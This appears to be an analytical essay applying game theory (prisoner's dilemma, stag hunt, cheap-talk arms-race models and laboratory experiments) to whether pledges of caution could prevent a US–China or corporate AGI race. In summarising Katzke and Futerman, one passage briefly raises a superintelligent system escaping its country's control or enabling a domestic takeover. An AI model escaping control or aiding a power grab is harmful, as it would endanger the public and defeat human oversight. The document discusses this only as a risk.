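Abraham and colleagues give a formula for telling when the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Despite their title, they do not claim that it must be one. The country that builds AGI first gets a payoff of A, and the other gets a smaller payoff, B. If both work at the same speed, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, the added risk of catastrophe lowers both countries' payoffs by c.

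Accelerating alone then gives a country an expected gain of (0.5 − x) × (A − B), before the cost c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is greater than c, and what they call a coordination game, with the structure of a stag hunt, if it is smaller. For example, if A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.25, the gain is 20, so a cost of 10 produces a prisoner's dilemma and a cost of 30 produces a stag hunt. Their payoffs also imply that, in a stag hunt with a gain of 20, holding back is worthwhile only if a country is at least 20 ÷ c confident that its rival will hold back too. That threshold is two-thirds if c is 30 and one-fifth if c is 100.

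Abraham and colleagues say little about chicken, which they think would require generally unrealistic conditions, such as a slower country being more likely to finish first. That conclusion depends on the danger being the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Under that assumption, a country whose rival has accelerated adds no danger by following, so it always follows. In the example above, chicken arises because a second racer makes catastrophe much more likely. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that letting a second racer increase the danger would change the game.

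They also consider a race that lasts many rounds, in which AGI might arrive in any of them. Suppose both countries agree to go slowly, and to accelerate for good if either one breaks the agreement. The country that breaks it gains an advantage only if AGI arrives before the other can respond, but the risk of catastrophe remains. Leaving aside any profits along the way, their formulas imply that breaking the agreement is not worthwhile if the gain from accelerating, multiplied by the chance that AGI arrives in the current round, is less than c. With a gain of 20 and a cost c of 10, values that would create a prisoner's dilemma if the countries chose only once, the agreement holds if that chance is below one half. So a pledge might be worth keeping while AGI seems distant but not as it gets closer. The agreement also works only if each country can tell when the other has accelerated.

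Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. They start from their opponents' assumption that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and conclude that such an advantage makes racing dangerous even for the winner. Rivals would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would threaten its own country if it escaped control. Even a controlled system could let the few people who commanded it take over their own state. Katzke and Futerman therefore think that both the United States and China would prefer that nobody built superintelligence, and that each would hold back if it believed the other would.

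How much trust this requires depends on how much a state loses by holding back instead of racing when its rival races, compared with how much it gains by holding back when its rival does too. Katzke and Futerman say that a state can tolerate more doubt about its rival as the gap widens between the outcomes of joint restraint and a joint race, but that is not always true. Suppose that in the stag hunt above, a racing rival did an extra 100 of harm to the developer whether or not the developer also raced. The gap would grow from 60 to 160, but the developer would still need to be two-thirds sure that its rival would hold back.

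Katzke and Futerman's own illustrations give very different answers about how sure a state must be that its rival will cooperate before it should cooperate too. Their payoff table describes a trust dilemma only if the column player's payoff comes first in each cell, contrary to the usual convention. On that reading, a state should cooperate if it thinks there is at least a one in nine chance that its rival will. But they also imagine that the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If the United States regards domination by China as no better than extinction, building it is the safer choice, and the United States would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would too. The risks of war and of a takeover at home would lower that figure, but Katzke and Futerman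 do not estimate by how much.

The same thing happens in the stag hunt above if a rival's victory is as bad as a catastrophe. A developer that held back alone would get −100 instead of −30, so it would need to be 90% sure that its rival would hold back too, up from two-thirds. Fear of the rival therefore makes trust harder, unlike fear of the technology, which makes it easier.

Katzke and Futerman do not expect words to provide this trust. They call a public statement a "relatively weak commitment device", because a state that breaks its word may lose credibility, but no realistic penalty would outweigh its survival. They place more hope in verification, which could be good enough without being perfect. They also suggest that two states might trust each other because each could see the other was rational. That seems too optimistic, since a rational state in a stag hunt will race if it expects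 its rival to.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the prisoner's dilemma for similar reasons. They think its advocates underestimate the dangers of racing, such as a war to stop a rival's project or a gradual transfer of power from people to AI systems. They also think its advocates overestimate the benefit of winning, since the first country to build AGI might not be able to dominate the rest. They concede that racing may be justified if the rival is certain to race, but they find that certainty implausible and think a country can influence what its rival does. A country that should race only if its rival will is in a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

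An economic model of competing companies suggests that the game can change with a small change in the danger. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, consider two firms that can release a possibly unsafe AI system now, or test it first and release it later. A firm pays for the harm if its system is unsafe, but a firm that releases a safe system first keeps most of the later market. Suppose a safe system earns a sole supplier 100 in each period and an unsafe one costs it 100. Suppose also that tests catch every fault, that the two systems are either both safe or both unsafe, and that a firm which goes first alone keeps 90% of the later market. Their formulas then give each firm these average profits:

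| Chance that the systems are unsafe | Both wait | Waits alone | Releases early alone | Both release early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 22.5 | 4.5 | 30.5 | 17.5 |
| 60% | 20 | 4 | 16 | 10 |
| 65% | 17.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

At 55%, the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma, and both release early. At 60%, they are in a stag hunt. Each would prefer that both wait, but will release early if it expects the other to. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom driven by fear of missing out. At 65%, each does better by waiting, whatever the other does. Two firms whose estimates differed by five percentage points could therefore disagree about which game they were playing. In the first two cases, a firm that planned to release early would still want its rival to wait, so a promise to wait would not be self-signaling.

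Choi and colleagues find a fourth pattern when tests are unreliable and the two firms' systems have the same faults. One firm releases early and the other waits. The firms choose opposite actions, as in chicken, but here the one that waits can earn more because it learns from its rival's experience at no risk to itself.

The model applies less well to a catastrophe that would strike both rivals, because each firm bears the cost only of its own unsafe release and loses nothing directly when its rival's system does harm. It applies most closely to a promise to delay a product, made by a company that mainly fears being held liable.

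Rendall and colleagues question whether the United States and China are racing to superintelligence at all. They see neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and point out that the United States has allowed Nvidia to sell its advanced H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They also think China does not seem, at least in public, to be trying to reach superintelligence first. They do not set out payoffs, but warn that China may feel compelled to race if the American story of a race becomes widely accepted. That could happen in a stag hunt, where a country races because it expects its rival to, but not in a prisoner's dilemma, where China would race whatever Americans said.

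In a stag hunt, talk of racing is also easier to believe than talk of caution. With the payoffs above, a developer does worse if its rival expects it to race, whether it plans to race (−10 instead of 40) or hold back (−30 instead of 50). It has no reason to tell its rival falsely that it will race, so the rival has reason to take such a claim seriously. This reasoning does not apply to claims meant for someone else. Rendall and colleagues suspect that some Americans exaggerate the Chinese threat, and note that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies. The Chinese government would have to work out whether such a claim reflected American plans or was meant to win an argument in Washington.

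## How can talk prevent a race when every side wants its rival to hold back?

A developer that plans to race wants its rival to hold back just as much as a careful developer does, so either would pledge caution if the pledge might persuade the rival. Aumann concluded that such a promise conveys nothing. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) find that costless messages can still cut the chance of an arms race from certainty to almost zero, even when every player has this motive to mislead. Their players are countries buying weapons, but they say the argument applies wherever players would hold back if sure the others would too, and each has its own private reasons for acting.

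### The payoffs

Two countries decide at the same time whether to arm. Arming costs a country c. A country that arms while the other holds back also gains µ from having the better weapons, and a country that holds back while the other arms loses d. The payoffs to the country whose choices the rows describe are:

| | Other country arms | Other country holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Arms | −c | µ − c |
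| Holds back | −d | 0 |

Both countries know µ and d, but each knows only its own cost c, which is its type. This cost reflects the leader's preferences as well as money, so it is higher for a leader who would rather spend the money on fighting poverty and lower for one who enjoys the prestige of new weapons. Baliga and Sjöström assume that the two costs are independent draws from the same distribution, between zero and a maximum below d. F(c) is the probability that a country's cost is c or less.

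Every country's cost of arming is below d, so a country that is sure the other will arm will arm too. A country whose cost is above µ will hold back if it is sure the other will, so two such countries are in a stag hunt. A country whose cost is below µ is a dominant-strategy type, which arms whatever the other does. Every type gains if the other country holds back, by µ if it arms and by d if it does not.

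### How a few determined racers make everyone race

The economist Thomas Schelling illustrated the danger in 1960 with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to. The political scientist Robert Jervis blamed such spirals partly on people failing to understand them. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, countries that understand the spiral perfectly still fall into it.

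Suppose a country thinks its rival will arm with probability p. Holding back gives it an average payoff of −pd, where d is its loss if only the rival arms. Arming gives it (1 − p)µ − c, where µ is its gain if only it arms and c is its cost of arming. It therefore arms if c is below (1 − p)µ + pd. If costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, d is 2 and µ is about 0.00274, only 0.27% of countries are dominant-strategy types, meaning they do better by arming whatever the rival does.

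Everyone knows that those 0.27% will arm, which is enough to make countries with costs up to 0.0082 arm too, in self-defence. Everyone can work this out as well, so the chance of facing an armed rival is at least 0.82%, and countries with costs up to 0.019 arm. The same reasoning raises the share that arms to 4.1%, 8.5%, 17%, 35%, 69% and finally 100%. Both countries arm for certain, although each is 99.7% sure that the other would prefer mutual restraint.

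Baliga and Sjöström call this a contagion. Nothing stops it if the distribution of costs meets what they call the multiplier condition:

F(c) × d ≥ c, for every possible cost c

A country with cost c that expects every country with a lower cost to arm would lose F(c) × d on average by holding back, while arming would cost it c. If the condition holds, F(c) × d is at least c, so the country arms, and so does the country with the next higher cost. In the example, F(c) × d is 2c, which is always at least c. Under this condition, an arms race is the only equilibrium for any µ above zero.

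Restraint can survive without talk if tough types are rare enough. Suppose F(c) is c² instead of c, so that 1% of countries have costs below 0.1, down from 10%. The multiplier condition then fails for every cost below one half. To keep dominant-strategy types as common as before, at 0.27%, µ has to rise to about 0.052. The contagion then stops at a cost of about 0.059, because too few countries have costs in that range to frighten others into arming. Only 0.35% of countries arm, so neither side arms in 99.3% of cases. Both sides arming is still an equilibrium too, since arming is always the best reply to a rival that is sure to arm.

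A few countries that would never race can also halt the contagion. *The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström 2011) allows some costs to exceed d, so some countries would hold back even against a rival certain to arm. If costs in the first example ran evenly from 0 to 2.2, one country in eleven would do so. By the paper's formula, only about 1.4% of countries would then arm, and this would be the only equilibrium. So the pledges matter most when no country would hold back against a rival certain to arm and low costs are common.

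### Why racers will not identify themselves

Talk doesn't work if countries with costs below some cutoff are meant to say Hawk, an aggressive message, and the rest Dove, a conciliatory one. A country that hears Hawk is likely to arm in self-defence, so the keenest racers would do better to say Dove.

Baliga and Sjöström prove that no cutoff solves this problem. Countries that would arm whatever their rival does will say Hawk only if the rival is at least as likely to hold back after hearing Hawk as after hearing Dove. That would require countries that say Dove to hold back against a rival that says Hawk.

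A country exactly at the cutoff should be indifferent between the two messages. If it said Hawk, it could match its opponent every time, holding back against doves and arming against hawks. If it said Dove, its opponent would hold back no more often, and it would sometimes hold back against a hawk that armed. It would therefore strictly prefer to say Hawk, and so would countries just above the cutoff, which are supposed to say Dove. The arrangement fails, and both countries arm whatever they say.

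### Why the toughest and the most peaceful both say Dove

The equilibrium that works has three groups of countries. The very tough have costs below a cutoff cL, and they include all the dominant-strategy types. The fairly tough have costs between cL and a higher cutoff, cH. The normal types have costs above cH. Both countries speak at the same time. The fairly tough say Hawk, while the very tough and the normal types say Dove. What happens next depends on who has met whom:

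| | Very tough (says Dove) | Fairly tough (says Hawk) | Normal (says Dove) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very tough (says Dove) | Both arm | Both arm | Only the very tough country arms |
| Fairly tough (says Hawk) | Both arm | Neither arms | Both arm |
| Normal (says Dove) | Only the very tough country arms | Both arm | Neither arms |

If both countries say Hawk, both hold back. Saying Hawk reveals that a country is not the type that arms whatever its rival does, so each can hold back if it expects the other to. If one says Hawk and the other says Dove, each expects the other to arm, and arming is the best reply. If both say Dove, the normal types risk holding back, and the very tough types exploit them by arming.

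Every country wants its rival to hold back, but countries differ in how much they value knowing what the rival will do. Saying Dove gives the best chance that the rival will hold back but leaves the speaker unsure whether it will. Saying Hawk gives a much smaller chance, but the speaker then knows what the rival will do and can match it. Very tough countries say Dove because they will arm in nearly every case and have little use for that knowledge. Normal types also say Dove, because they find arming so expensive that they would rather hold back without being sure the rival will. Fairly tough countries care most about matching, so they say Hawk.

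Baliga and Sjöström find the cutoffs from the countries that are exactly indifferent. A country at cL is choosing between saying Hawk and saying Dove with the intention of arming. The two plans give different results only against some opponents. If it meets a fairly tough country, saying Hawk spares it the cost of arming. If it meets a normal one, saying Dove lets it arm alone and gain µ. These advantages balance when:

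[F(cH) − F(cL)] × cL = [1 − F(cH)] × µ

The left bracket is the share of fairly tough countries, and the right bracket is the share of normal ones. A country with a cost above cL saves more by not having to arm, so it prefers Hawk, while a country with a lower cost prefers to lie.

A country at cH is choosing between saying Hawk and saying Dove sincerely, meaning that it will hold back if it hears Dove in return. If it says Hawk, it pays cH to arm against everyone except the fairly tough. If it says Dove, it pays cH only against the fairly tough, but it loses d whenever it trusts a very tough country. After rearranging, the balance is:

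[1 − 2 × (F(cH) − F(cL))] × cH = F(cL) × d

A country with a higher cost than cH has more to lose from the extra arming that Hawk brings, so it says Dove.

One more condition has to hold for normal types to keep their side of the bargain after two Doves. Let c* be the cost at which a country that has said and heard Dove is indifferent between arming and holding back:

[1 − F(cH)] × (µ − c*) − F(cL) × c* = −F(cL) × d

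The left side is its payoff from arming against normal and very tough types, and the right side is its loss from holding back against very tough types. Normal types hold back as long as c* is below cH, and very tough types arm as long as c* is above cL.

### A worked case

With costs spread evenly from 0 to 1, d = 2 and µ ≈ 0.00274, these equations give cL ≈ 0.044, cH ≈ 0.10 and c* ≈ 0.097. So 4.4% of countries are very tough, 5.6% are fairly tough and 90% are normal. The average payoffs of one country from each group show why they choose different messages:

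| Cost of arming | Says Hawk | Says Dove, then arms | Says Dove, holds back if it hears Dove | No talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 (very tough) | −0.0189 | −0.0175 | −0.0900 | −0.0200 |
| 0.07 (fairly tough) | −0.0661 | −0.0675 | −0.0928 | −0.0700 |
| 0.50 (normal) | −0.4722 | −0.4975 | −0.1167 | −0.5000 |

Each country does best by sending the message its group is supposed to send, and does better than it would without talk. Without talk, both countries always arm. When they can talk, neither arms about 81% of the time, only one arms about 8%, and both arm about 11%.

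The messages can prevent a race even though hearing Dove slightly raises a country's estimate of the chance that its rival is very tough. That estimate is 4.4% before the countries speak and 4.7% after hearing Dove, because the fairly tough say Hawk, leaving the very tough as a larger share of those who say Dove. A country would therefore be wrong to take the pledge as evidence that its rival is not a determined racer.

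Talk prevents a race by separating out the middle types, the countries with costs between 0.044 and 0.10, which say Hawk. Without talk, if countries expected the very tough 4.4% to arm, those with costs up to about 0.09 would arm too. That would lead countries with costs up to about 0.19 to arm, and so on until everyone armed. After both sides say Dove, the 4.7% chance of a very tough opponent is still enough to make any country with a cost below 0.097 arm. But the middle types have all said Hawk, so none remain to arm in response to the very tough types, and the normal types can hold back.

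As a result, the normal types lose 2 in the 4.4% of encounters in which they trust a very tough country. Baliga and Sjöström argue that no equilibrium with talk can avoid such losses unless it makes an arms race certain. Avoiding them would require the dominant-strategy types to reveal themselves, which they never want to do because it would alert their opponents.

The model's mechanism also requires both sides to speak and both to act, so it does not apply when one developer pledges caution and its rival does not reply.

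### How rare do determined racers have to be?

Baliga and Sjöström's main theorem is that the chance that a country arms can be made as small as anyone likes by making µ small enough. They need the multiplier condition and a technical assumption about the smoothness of F. The theorem does not specify how small µ has to be, but the equations do for any particular distribution. With costs spread evenly from 0 to 1 and d = 2, µ is also the share of dominant-strategy types, and the results are:

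| Share of dominant-strategy types | Neither arms | One arms alone | Both arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0006% | 99% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 0.27% | 81% | 8% | 11% |
| 1% | 68% | 12% | 21% |
| 2% | 58% | 12% | 30% |
| 3.7% | 47% | 8% | 45% |

If more than about 3.7% of countries, or one in 27, are determined racers, the equations have no solution and this equilibrium disappears. Without talk, both countries would arm in every row of the table, so talk helps a lot even when determined racers are merely uncommon. But peace is nearly certain only when their share falls to about six in a million.

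The limit is stricter when falling behind is worse. If d were 10 instead of 2, the equilibrium would exist only if dominant-strategy types made up less than about 0.6% of countries. Trusting one of these types would do more damage, so normal types would trust only if such types were even rarer. Rivals that see each other's victory as a disaster would therefore find it harder to use this kind of talk than rivals that see it as a setback.

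### Sincere and insincere doves in history

Baliga and Sjöström illustrate the strategies with past negotiations. In 1912, Britain hoped to avoid a race with Germany in Dreadnoughts, the most powerful battleships of the time, so Winston Churchill proposed a "naval holiday", a pause in building during 1913. Baliga and Sjöström describe this as a sincere dovish strategy, because Britain meant to arm only if Germany did not respond in kind. Germany took a hawkish line, and both countries built ships.

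Britain tried much the same approach in 1935, when a naval accord limited the German fleet to 35% of the size of Britain's. The British knew they could not easily assess Hitler's military strength but thought trusting him was worth the risk. Hitler was an insincere dove, who signed agreements he did not intend to keep. His propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, boasted in 1940 that Germany had hidden its aims from its enemies until it was better armed than they were.

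In 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to a partial ban on nuclear tests. Baliga and Sjöström suggest that both may have been sincere doves, which would make the ban an example of the good case, where two normal types meet.

The three cases match three cells of the table of outcomes, but they are not strong evidence for the model, because Baliga and Sjöström chose the labels knowing how each story had ended. The test ban was also more than cheap talk, since other countries could detect atmospheric nuclear explosions from a distance. None of the cases shows the model's strangest prediction, that two self-declared hawks will both hold back. The closest is Ronald Reagan, who denounced the Soviet Union as an "evil empire" and later concluded successful arms control talks with it. But he did so only after he became convinced that the Soviet Union would not take advantage of the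 United States, whereas the model's hawks trust each other as soon as they have spoken.

### Is the advantage of racing alone small in AI?

For AI developers, µ is what a racer gains if its rival holds back instead of racing too. In the stag hunt used earlier for two developers who fear catastrophe, a racer gets 40 against a cautious rival and −10 against another racer, so µ is 50. By the same method, d is 80 and the cost c is 60. The game is a stag hunt because c lies between µ and d. But µ is large enough that, if developers' hidden costs were spread evenly between 0 and 80, five in eight of them would have costs below 50 and would race whatever their rivals did. With evenly spread costs, Baliga and Sjöström's equations have no solution if more than one in eight developers is a dominant-strategy type, whatever the value of d.

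In that example, µ is large because a lone racer takes the whole prize, and the danger does not make the prize any smaller. The advantage of racing alone would be smaller if a rival could copy the leader's system within weeks, or if a lead brought little power or profit. But the people most worried about a race tend to believe that the first to build superintelligence might dominate everyone else. If they are right, pledges of this kind are unlikely to prevent a race. Baliga and Sjöström say that their results on talk do not apply to countries deciding whether to go to war when striking first brings a large advantage.

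Arguments that the AI race is a stag hunt, like those of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and of Katzke and Futerman, are not enough to answer this point. In the model's terms, they amount to a claim that the cost c is above µ for the United States and China. But talk works in the model only if each side is nearly certain that the other's cost is above µ, and a general argument about what states should want doesn't provide that certainty about a particular government or chief executive.

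In some models of AI competition, the payoffs in each round would, on their own, leave no room for talk to prevent a race. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a player who develops unsafely in a round gets 2.4 if the other is safe and 2 if the other is unsafe, while a player who develops safely gets 1 or 0.6 in the same two cases. Unsafe development gives the higher payoff either way, so players who looked only at the current round would all be dominant-strategy types, and no message could persuade them to hold back. Two unsafe players even do better in the round than two safe ones. Joint safety becomes better over the whole race only because risk builds up, once the maximum private risk of disaster exceeds about 13%.

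### Are rivals' reasons for racing independent?

The equilibrium also relies on each country's cost being unrelated to the other's. Some of a developer's reasons for racing are specific to it, such as its founder's ambitions or its investors' patience. But the likelihood that AI causes a catastrophe and the gain from succeeding first affect every rival, and each has only a rough estimate of them.

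In *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (Acharya and Ramsay 2013), the only uncertainty is shared. Neither of two countries knows whether military technology favours attack, which would put them in a prisoner's dilemma, or defence, which would put them in a stag hunt. Each privately receives an estimate with a small error. A country whose estimate only just favours defence has to allow that the other may have seen a prisoner's dilemma. If its estimate favours defence slightly more, it can rule that out, but it cannot be sure that the other country can do the same, and so on. As long as each country needs to be more than half sure that the other will cooperate before it will do so itself, neither ever cooperates, however strongly its own estimate favours defence.

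Talk mostly fails when every side wants its rival to hold back. Acharya and Ramsay prove that if only one country can speak and it has a finite list of messages, both countries still defect in every equilibrium. If both can speak and each has two messages, as in the Hawk and Dove equilibrium, the probability of cooperation is zero when each country gains from the other's restraint and must be more than about seven-eighths sure of it before holding back itself. They do not know whether talk would also fail with a lower threshold or more messages.

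They attribute the difference to the speakers' incentives. In the arms race with independent costs, some countries gain a lot from arming and others lose little by being cautious, so they are willing to take different risks and they choose different messages. When countries differ only in their estimates of the same fact, their incentives don't vary in this way, and no group has a special reason to say Hawk.

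Real rivals probably differ both in how dangerous they think AI is and in their ambitions. Baliga and Sjöström cite work by Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin suggesting that contagion would survive if a shared factor affected both countries' costs, provided their costs still varied enough individually. They don't claim that talk would still prevent a race under those conditions. If two developers disagree mainly about how dangerous AI is, the pessimistic results seem the better guide. Talk has a better chance if they agree about the danger and are unsure only of each other's ambitions.

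### One round and no inspectors

In the model, each country speaks once and acts once, and an insincere dove succeeds because its opponent finds out too late. AI developers make many decisions over several years. A developer that noticed a rival racing could stop holding back, which would limit its losses from trusting the rival. But a very tough developer could also keep its promises until the decisive moment, as Hitler's government did while it was weak. We cannot tell from a single-round model which of these would happen.

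The model also doesn't let a country check what it hears. Proof about even one side would help, because Baliga and Sjöström show that there is no contagion if one country's cost is common knowledge. In the worked case, if everyone knew that one country had a cost above 0.0082, both could hold back unless the other was a dominant-strategy type. About 99% of the time, neither would arm, compared with 81% when they can only talk. One developer that opened itself to inspection might therefore do more to prevent a race than two that exchanged pledges.

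Talk and inspection can also work together. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a small power that may have weapons of mass destruction and can refuse inspections. Cheap talk can trigger inspections when a mistake about its weapons would be especially harmful, but the tough messages that do so always come with a greater risk that weapons will spread.

### Would rivals talk this way?

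Even if an informative equilibrium exists, countries may not play it. Two countries could ignore each other's messages, as in any game of cheap talk, and both would then arm. The equations also have a second solution, which in the worked case puts the cutoffs at about 0.003 and 0.497, so nearly half of all countries say Hawk. Both sides then hold back only about half the time, because a Hawk meeting a Dove leads to a race. Even countries that had agreed to take each other's messages seriously would need to know which equilibrium they were in.

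The messages also have meanings that few listeners would guess. If two companies both announced that they would race, each would have to conclude that both were going to hold back. A company that answered its competitor's pledge of caution with a threat would have to expect a race that neither wanted. People who start from the ordinary meaning of a sentence, as Farrell and Rabin assume they do, would be unlikely to reach either conclusion. A message such as "we will race if you do" might come closer to what a fairly tough country is trying to convey.

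Saying Hawk must also carry little or no penalty. A fairly tough country gains very little by saying it, at most 0.003 in the worked case, compared with a loss of 2 for being caught unarmed. If public criticism for declaring an intention to race lowered the speaker's payoff by 0.003, the chance that neither side arms would fall from 81% to 73% in the new equilibrium. With a penalty above about 0.026, the equilibrium would vanish, because too many of the fairly tough would say Dove like everyone else. An AI company that openly promised to race might well face a larger penalty than that from regulators, staff or customers. Every company would then profess caution, and the pledge would no longer be useful, because it is informative only when fairly tough companies decline to make it.

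Talk may help even if people don't work all this out. In Khan's (2017) experiment based on the model, reported in *Essays in the Experimental Analysis of Conflict*, people who could exchange messages armed less often. But Baliga and Sjöström show that talk can also do harm, because a third party that wants a conflict can use it to start one.

Baliga (2023) points out in *Mutual Fear and Conflict* that the payoffs also allow a different kind of player. If µ is larger than d, some countries will want to arm when the other holds back and hold back when the other arms, as in chicken, and none will want to match its rival's choice. Fairly tough countries say Hawk only because they want to match, so this equilibrium cannot exist when no country wants to. A frightened developer could have the same preferences as in chicken if it thought a second racer would make catastrophe much more likely.

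## Do people believe and keep unbacked promises in experiments?

If Aumann is right, a promise to hunt stag should not affect how people play, because a hunter who meant to catch rabbits would make the same promise. Economists have tested this with students playing for small sums of money. In the games below, "cooperating" means hunting stag, or holding back in an arms race, and "playing safe" means catching rabbits.

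### Promising before the decision and after it

Charness ran his test in Barcelona with 252 students. One version of his stag hunt used Aumann's payoffs multiplied by ten. Each player got 90 if both cooperated and 70 if both played safe. If only one cooperated, that player got 0 and the other got 80. Two milder versions gave the lone cooperator 10 and 50 instead of 0. Students played ten rounds with changing, anonymous partners. In each pair, one player wrote down their intended action, and the other read it before both chose.

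Both players cooperated in 16% of pairs without messages and in 86% with them. Speakers promised to cooperate 95% of the time. They kept 94% of those promises, and 94% of the listeners who read one also cooperated. In the version with Aumann's payoffs, speakers kept 89% of their promises, slightly above the 87.5% at which a listener does better on average by cooperating.

Charness then reversed the order for 36 other students. The speaker marked an action on a decision sheet before writing a message about it, and everyone knew this. In 82% of cases speakers still claimed to have cooperated, but only 57% of those claims were true. Both players cooperated in 38% of pairs. In his version of the game, which paid a lone cooperator 10, a listener needed to be about 86% sure that the speaker had cooperated for cooperating to be worthwhile, so a listener who cooperated because of the message could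 expect to earn less than by not cooperating.

The results also varied a lot between groups. Charness re-paired students within groups of six, and this part of the experiment had only six groups. Two groups cooperated nearly all the time, two soon almost stopped cooperating, and two stayed mixed. When he counted each group as a single observation, he could not distinguish the results with the reversed order from those with no messages.

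In theory, it should not matter whether the speaker chooses her action before or after she speaks, since the listener cannot see her choice either way. But the results fit Farrell's view that Aumann's objection is strongest when the speaker has already chosen, because by then a lie can only help her. Of the 95 speakers who had already played safe, 63 said they had cooperated. A developer that pledges caution after starting a large training run is in a similar position, and a rival has reason to trust it less than a developer that has not yet decided what to do.

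Charness also had 18 students play a prisoner's dilemma with messages. Each player got 90 if both cooperated and 70 if neither did. If only one defected, the defector got 120 and the other got 10. Speakers promised to cooperate 79% of the time but kept only 10% of those promises, and few listeners believed them. Both players cooperated in 2 of 90 pairs. He did not run this game without messages, so we can't tell whether talk helped a little or not at all.

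### When a liar has nothing to gain

Clark and colleagues compared two stag hunts that differ in whether a player has a reason to lie. In both, each player gets 1,000 if both cooperate, and a lone cooperator gets nothing. In the Aumann version, a player who plays safe gets 900 if the other cooperates and 700 if not, so she wants the other to cooperate whatever she plans to do. In the fixed version, a player who plays safe gets 800 either way, so she gains nothing by misleading the other.

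The 160 subjects, recruited at the University of Manchester, played ten rounds, each against a new opponent. In half of the sessions, both players announced their intentions at the same time by computer before choosing. Players announced cooperation about equally often in the two versions, but kept their word much less often in the Aumann version:

| | Fixed version | Aumann version |
|---|---|---|
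| Both cooperated, without talk | 2% | 5.5% |
| Both cooperated, with talk | 70% | 18.5% |
| Announced cooperation and then cooperated | 87% | 45% |
| Only one cooperated, without talk | 30% | 27% |
| Only one cooperated, with talk | 13.5% | 47% |

The last two rows matter for anyone deciding whether to trust a pledge. In the Aumann version, talk persuaded some players to cooperate, but too few, so many more players cooperated alone and earned nothing than without talk. These rates imply that talk slightly lowered the average payoff, from about 649 to about 638. Two players who ignored each other and played safe would have earned 700 each. In the fixed version, talk raised the average payoff from about 684 to about 886.

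Besides giving players a reason to lie, the Aumann version made cooperating worthwhile only if a player was 87.5% sure the other would cooperate, compared with 80% in the fixed version. That gap seems too small to explain the results, since players behaved almost identically in the two versions when they could not talk.

Honest messages did not always produce cooperation either. Clark and colleagues ran another game in which players had a positive reason to tell the truth. Charness reports that they announced cooperation only about half the time and cooperated about 30% of the time. Clark and colleagues conclude that informative talk does not always lead players to the outcome that is best for both. Players can also use it to agree on the safe outcome.

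### One speaker or two

Charness reran the Aumann version of the Manchester game with 24 of his students, but had just one player in each pair send a written message. Both players cooperated in 84% of pairs, compared with 18.5% in Manchester. He suggests that two simultaneous announcements may be harder to interpret than one, that a handwritten promise may be more convincing than a message on a screen, or that students in Barcelona may have expected more of one another, but he could not tell which explanation was right. His players also kept meeting the same five people without knowing it, so trust could build in groups where early promises were kept.

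Earlier experiments point the other way. *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk* (Crawford, 1998) describes work by Russell Cooper and colleagues on the fixed version of the stag hunt. Without talk, both players cooperated in almost no pairs. This rose to 53% of pairs when one player could send a message and 90% when both could. Crawford explains that talk in a stag hunt reassures the players, and both need that reassurance.

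| Experiment | Can a player who plays safe gain by lying? | Who spoke | Both cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charness, Manchester payoffs | Yes | One player | 84% |
| Clark and colleagues | Yes | Both players | 18.5% |
| Cooper and colleagues | No | One player | 53% |
| Charness, Cooper's payoffs | No | One player | 72% |
| Cooper and colleagues | No | Both players | 90% |
| Clark and colleagues | No | Both players | 70% |

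The table suggests that exchanging promises works well when liars have nothing to gain. It is unclear whether it works when they do, because the two results for that case come from different laboratories and differ in several other ways.

Players who have to take different roles coordinate better when only one of them speaks. In Crawford's example, two people want to coordinate but each prefers a different outcome. They succeeded 41% of the time without talk, 55% when both spoke and 95% when only one did, almost always on the outcome the speaker preferred. Two developers in a game of chicken also need to settle who backs down, and a single speaker would have a strong incentive to tell the other to give way.

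### Promises compared with past conduct

An AI developer can hear its rivals' promises and also look at what they did last time. Duffy and Feltovich (2000), in *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words*, compared these two kinds of information using 260 subjects at the University of Pittsburgh. Each subject played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, ten of a stag hunt and ten of a game of chicken, with a new opponent every round. Some groups had no information about their opponents. In others, one player in each pair either told the other what they intended to do or had their previous action revealed to the other.

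| | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff if both cooperate | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Payoff for cooperating alone | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| Payoff for defecting alone | 80 | 55 | 80 |
| Payoff if both defect | 40 | 55 | 40 |
| Cooperation with no information | 22% | 61% | 54% |
| Cooperation with a message | 40% | 84% | 56% |
| Cooperation with past action revealed | 40% | 76% | 63% |

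Messages worked best in the stag hunt, where a defector earned 55 whatever the other player did and nobody had a reason to lie. In chicken, a player's past conduct raised cooperation more than a message did. In the prisoner's dilemma, the two raised cooperation equally.

Messages nearly doubled cooperation in the Pittsburgh prisoner's dilemma, even though a promise to cooperate there is neither self-committing nor self-signaling. Most players still defected. The payoffs may explain why the Pittsburgh players kept more promises than Charness's players in Barcelona. In Pittsburgh, a player gained 10 by defecting against a cooperator, and mutual cooperation paid each player 30 more than mutual defection. In Barcelona, those figures were 30 and 20.

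In a trust game run by Bracht and Feltovich, an investor had to rely on an allocator who decided how to divide the proceeds. Showing the investor what the allocator had done before raised cooperation substantially, while a message from the allocator had little effect.

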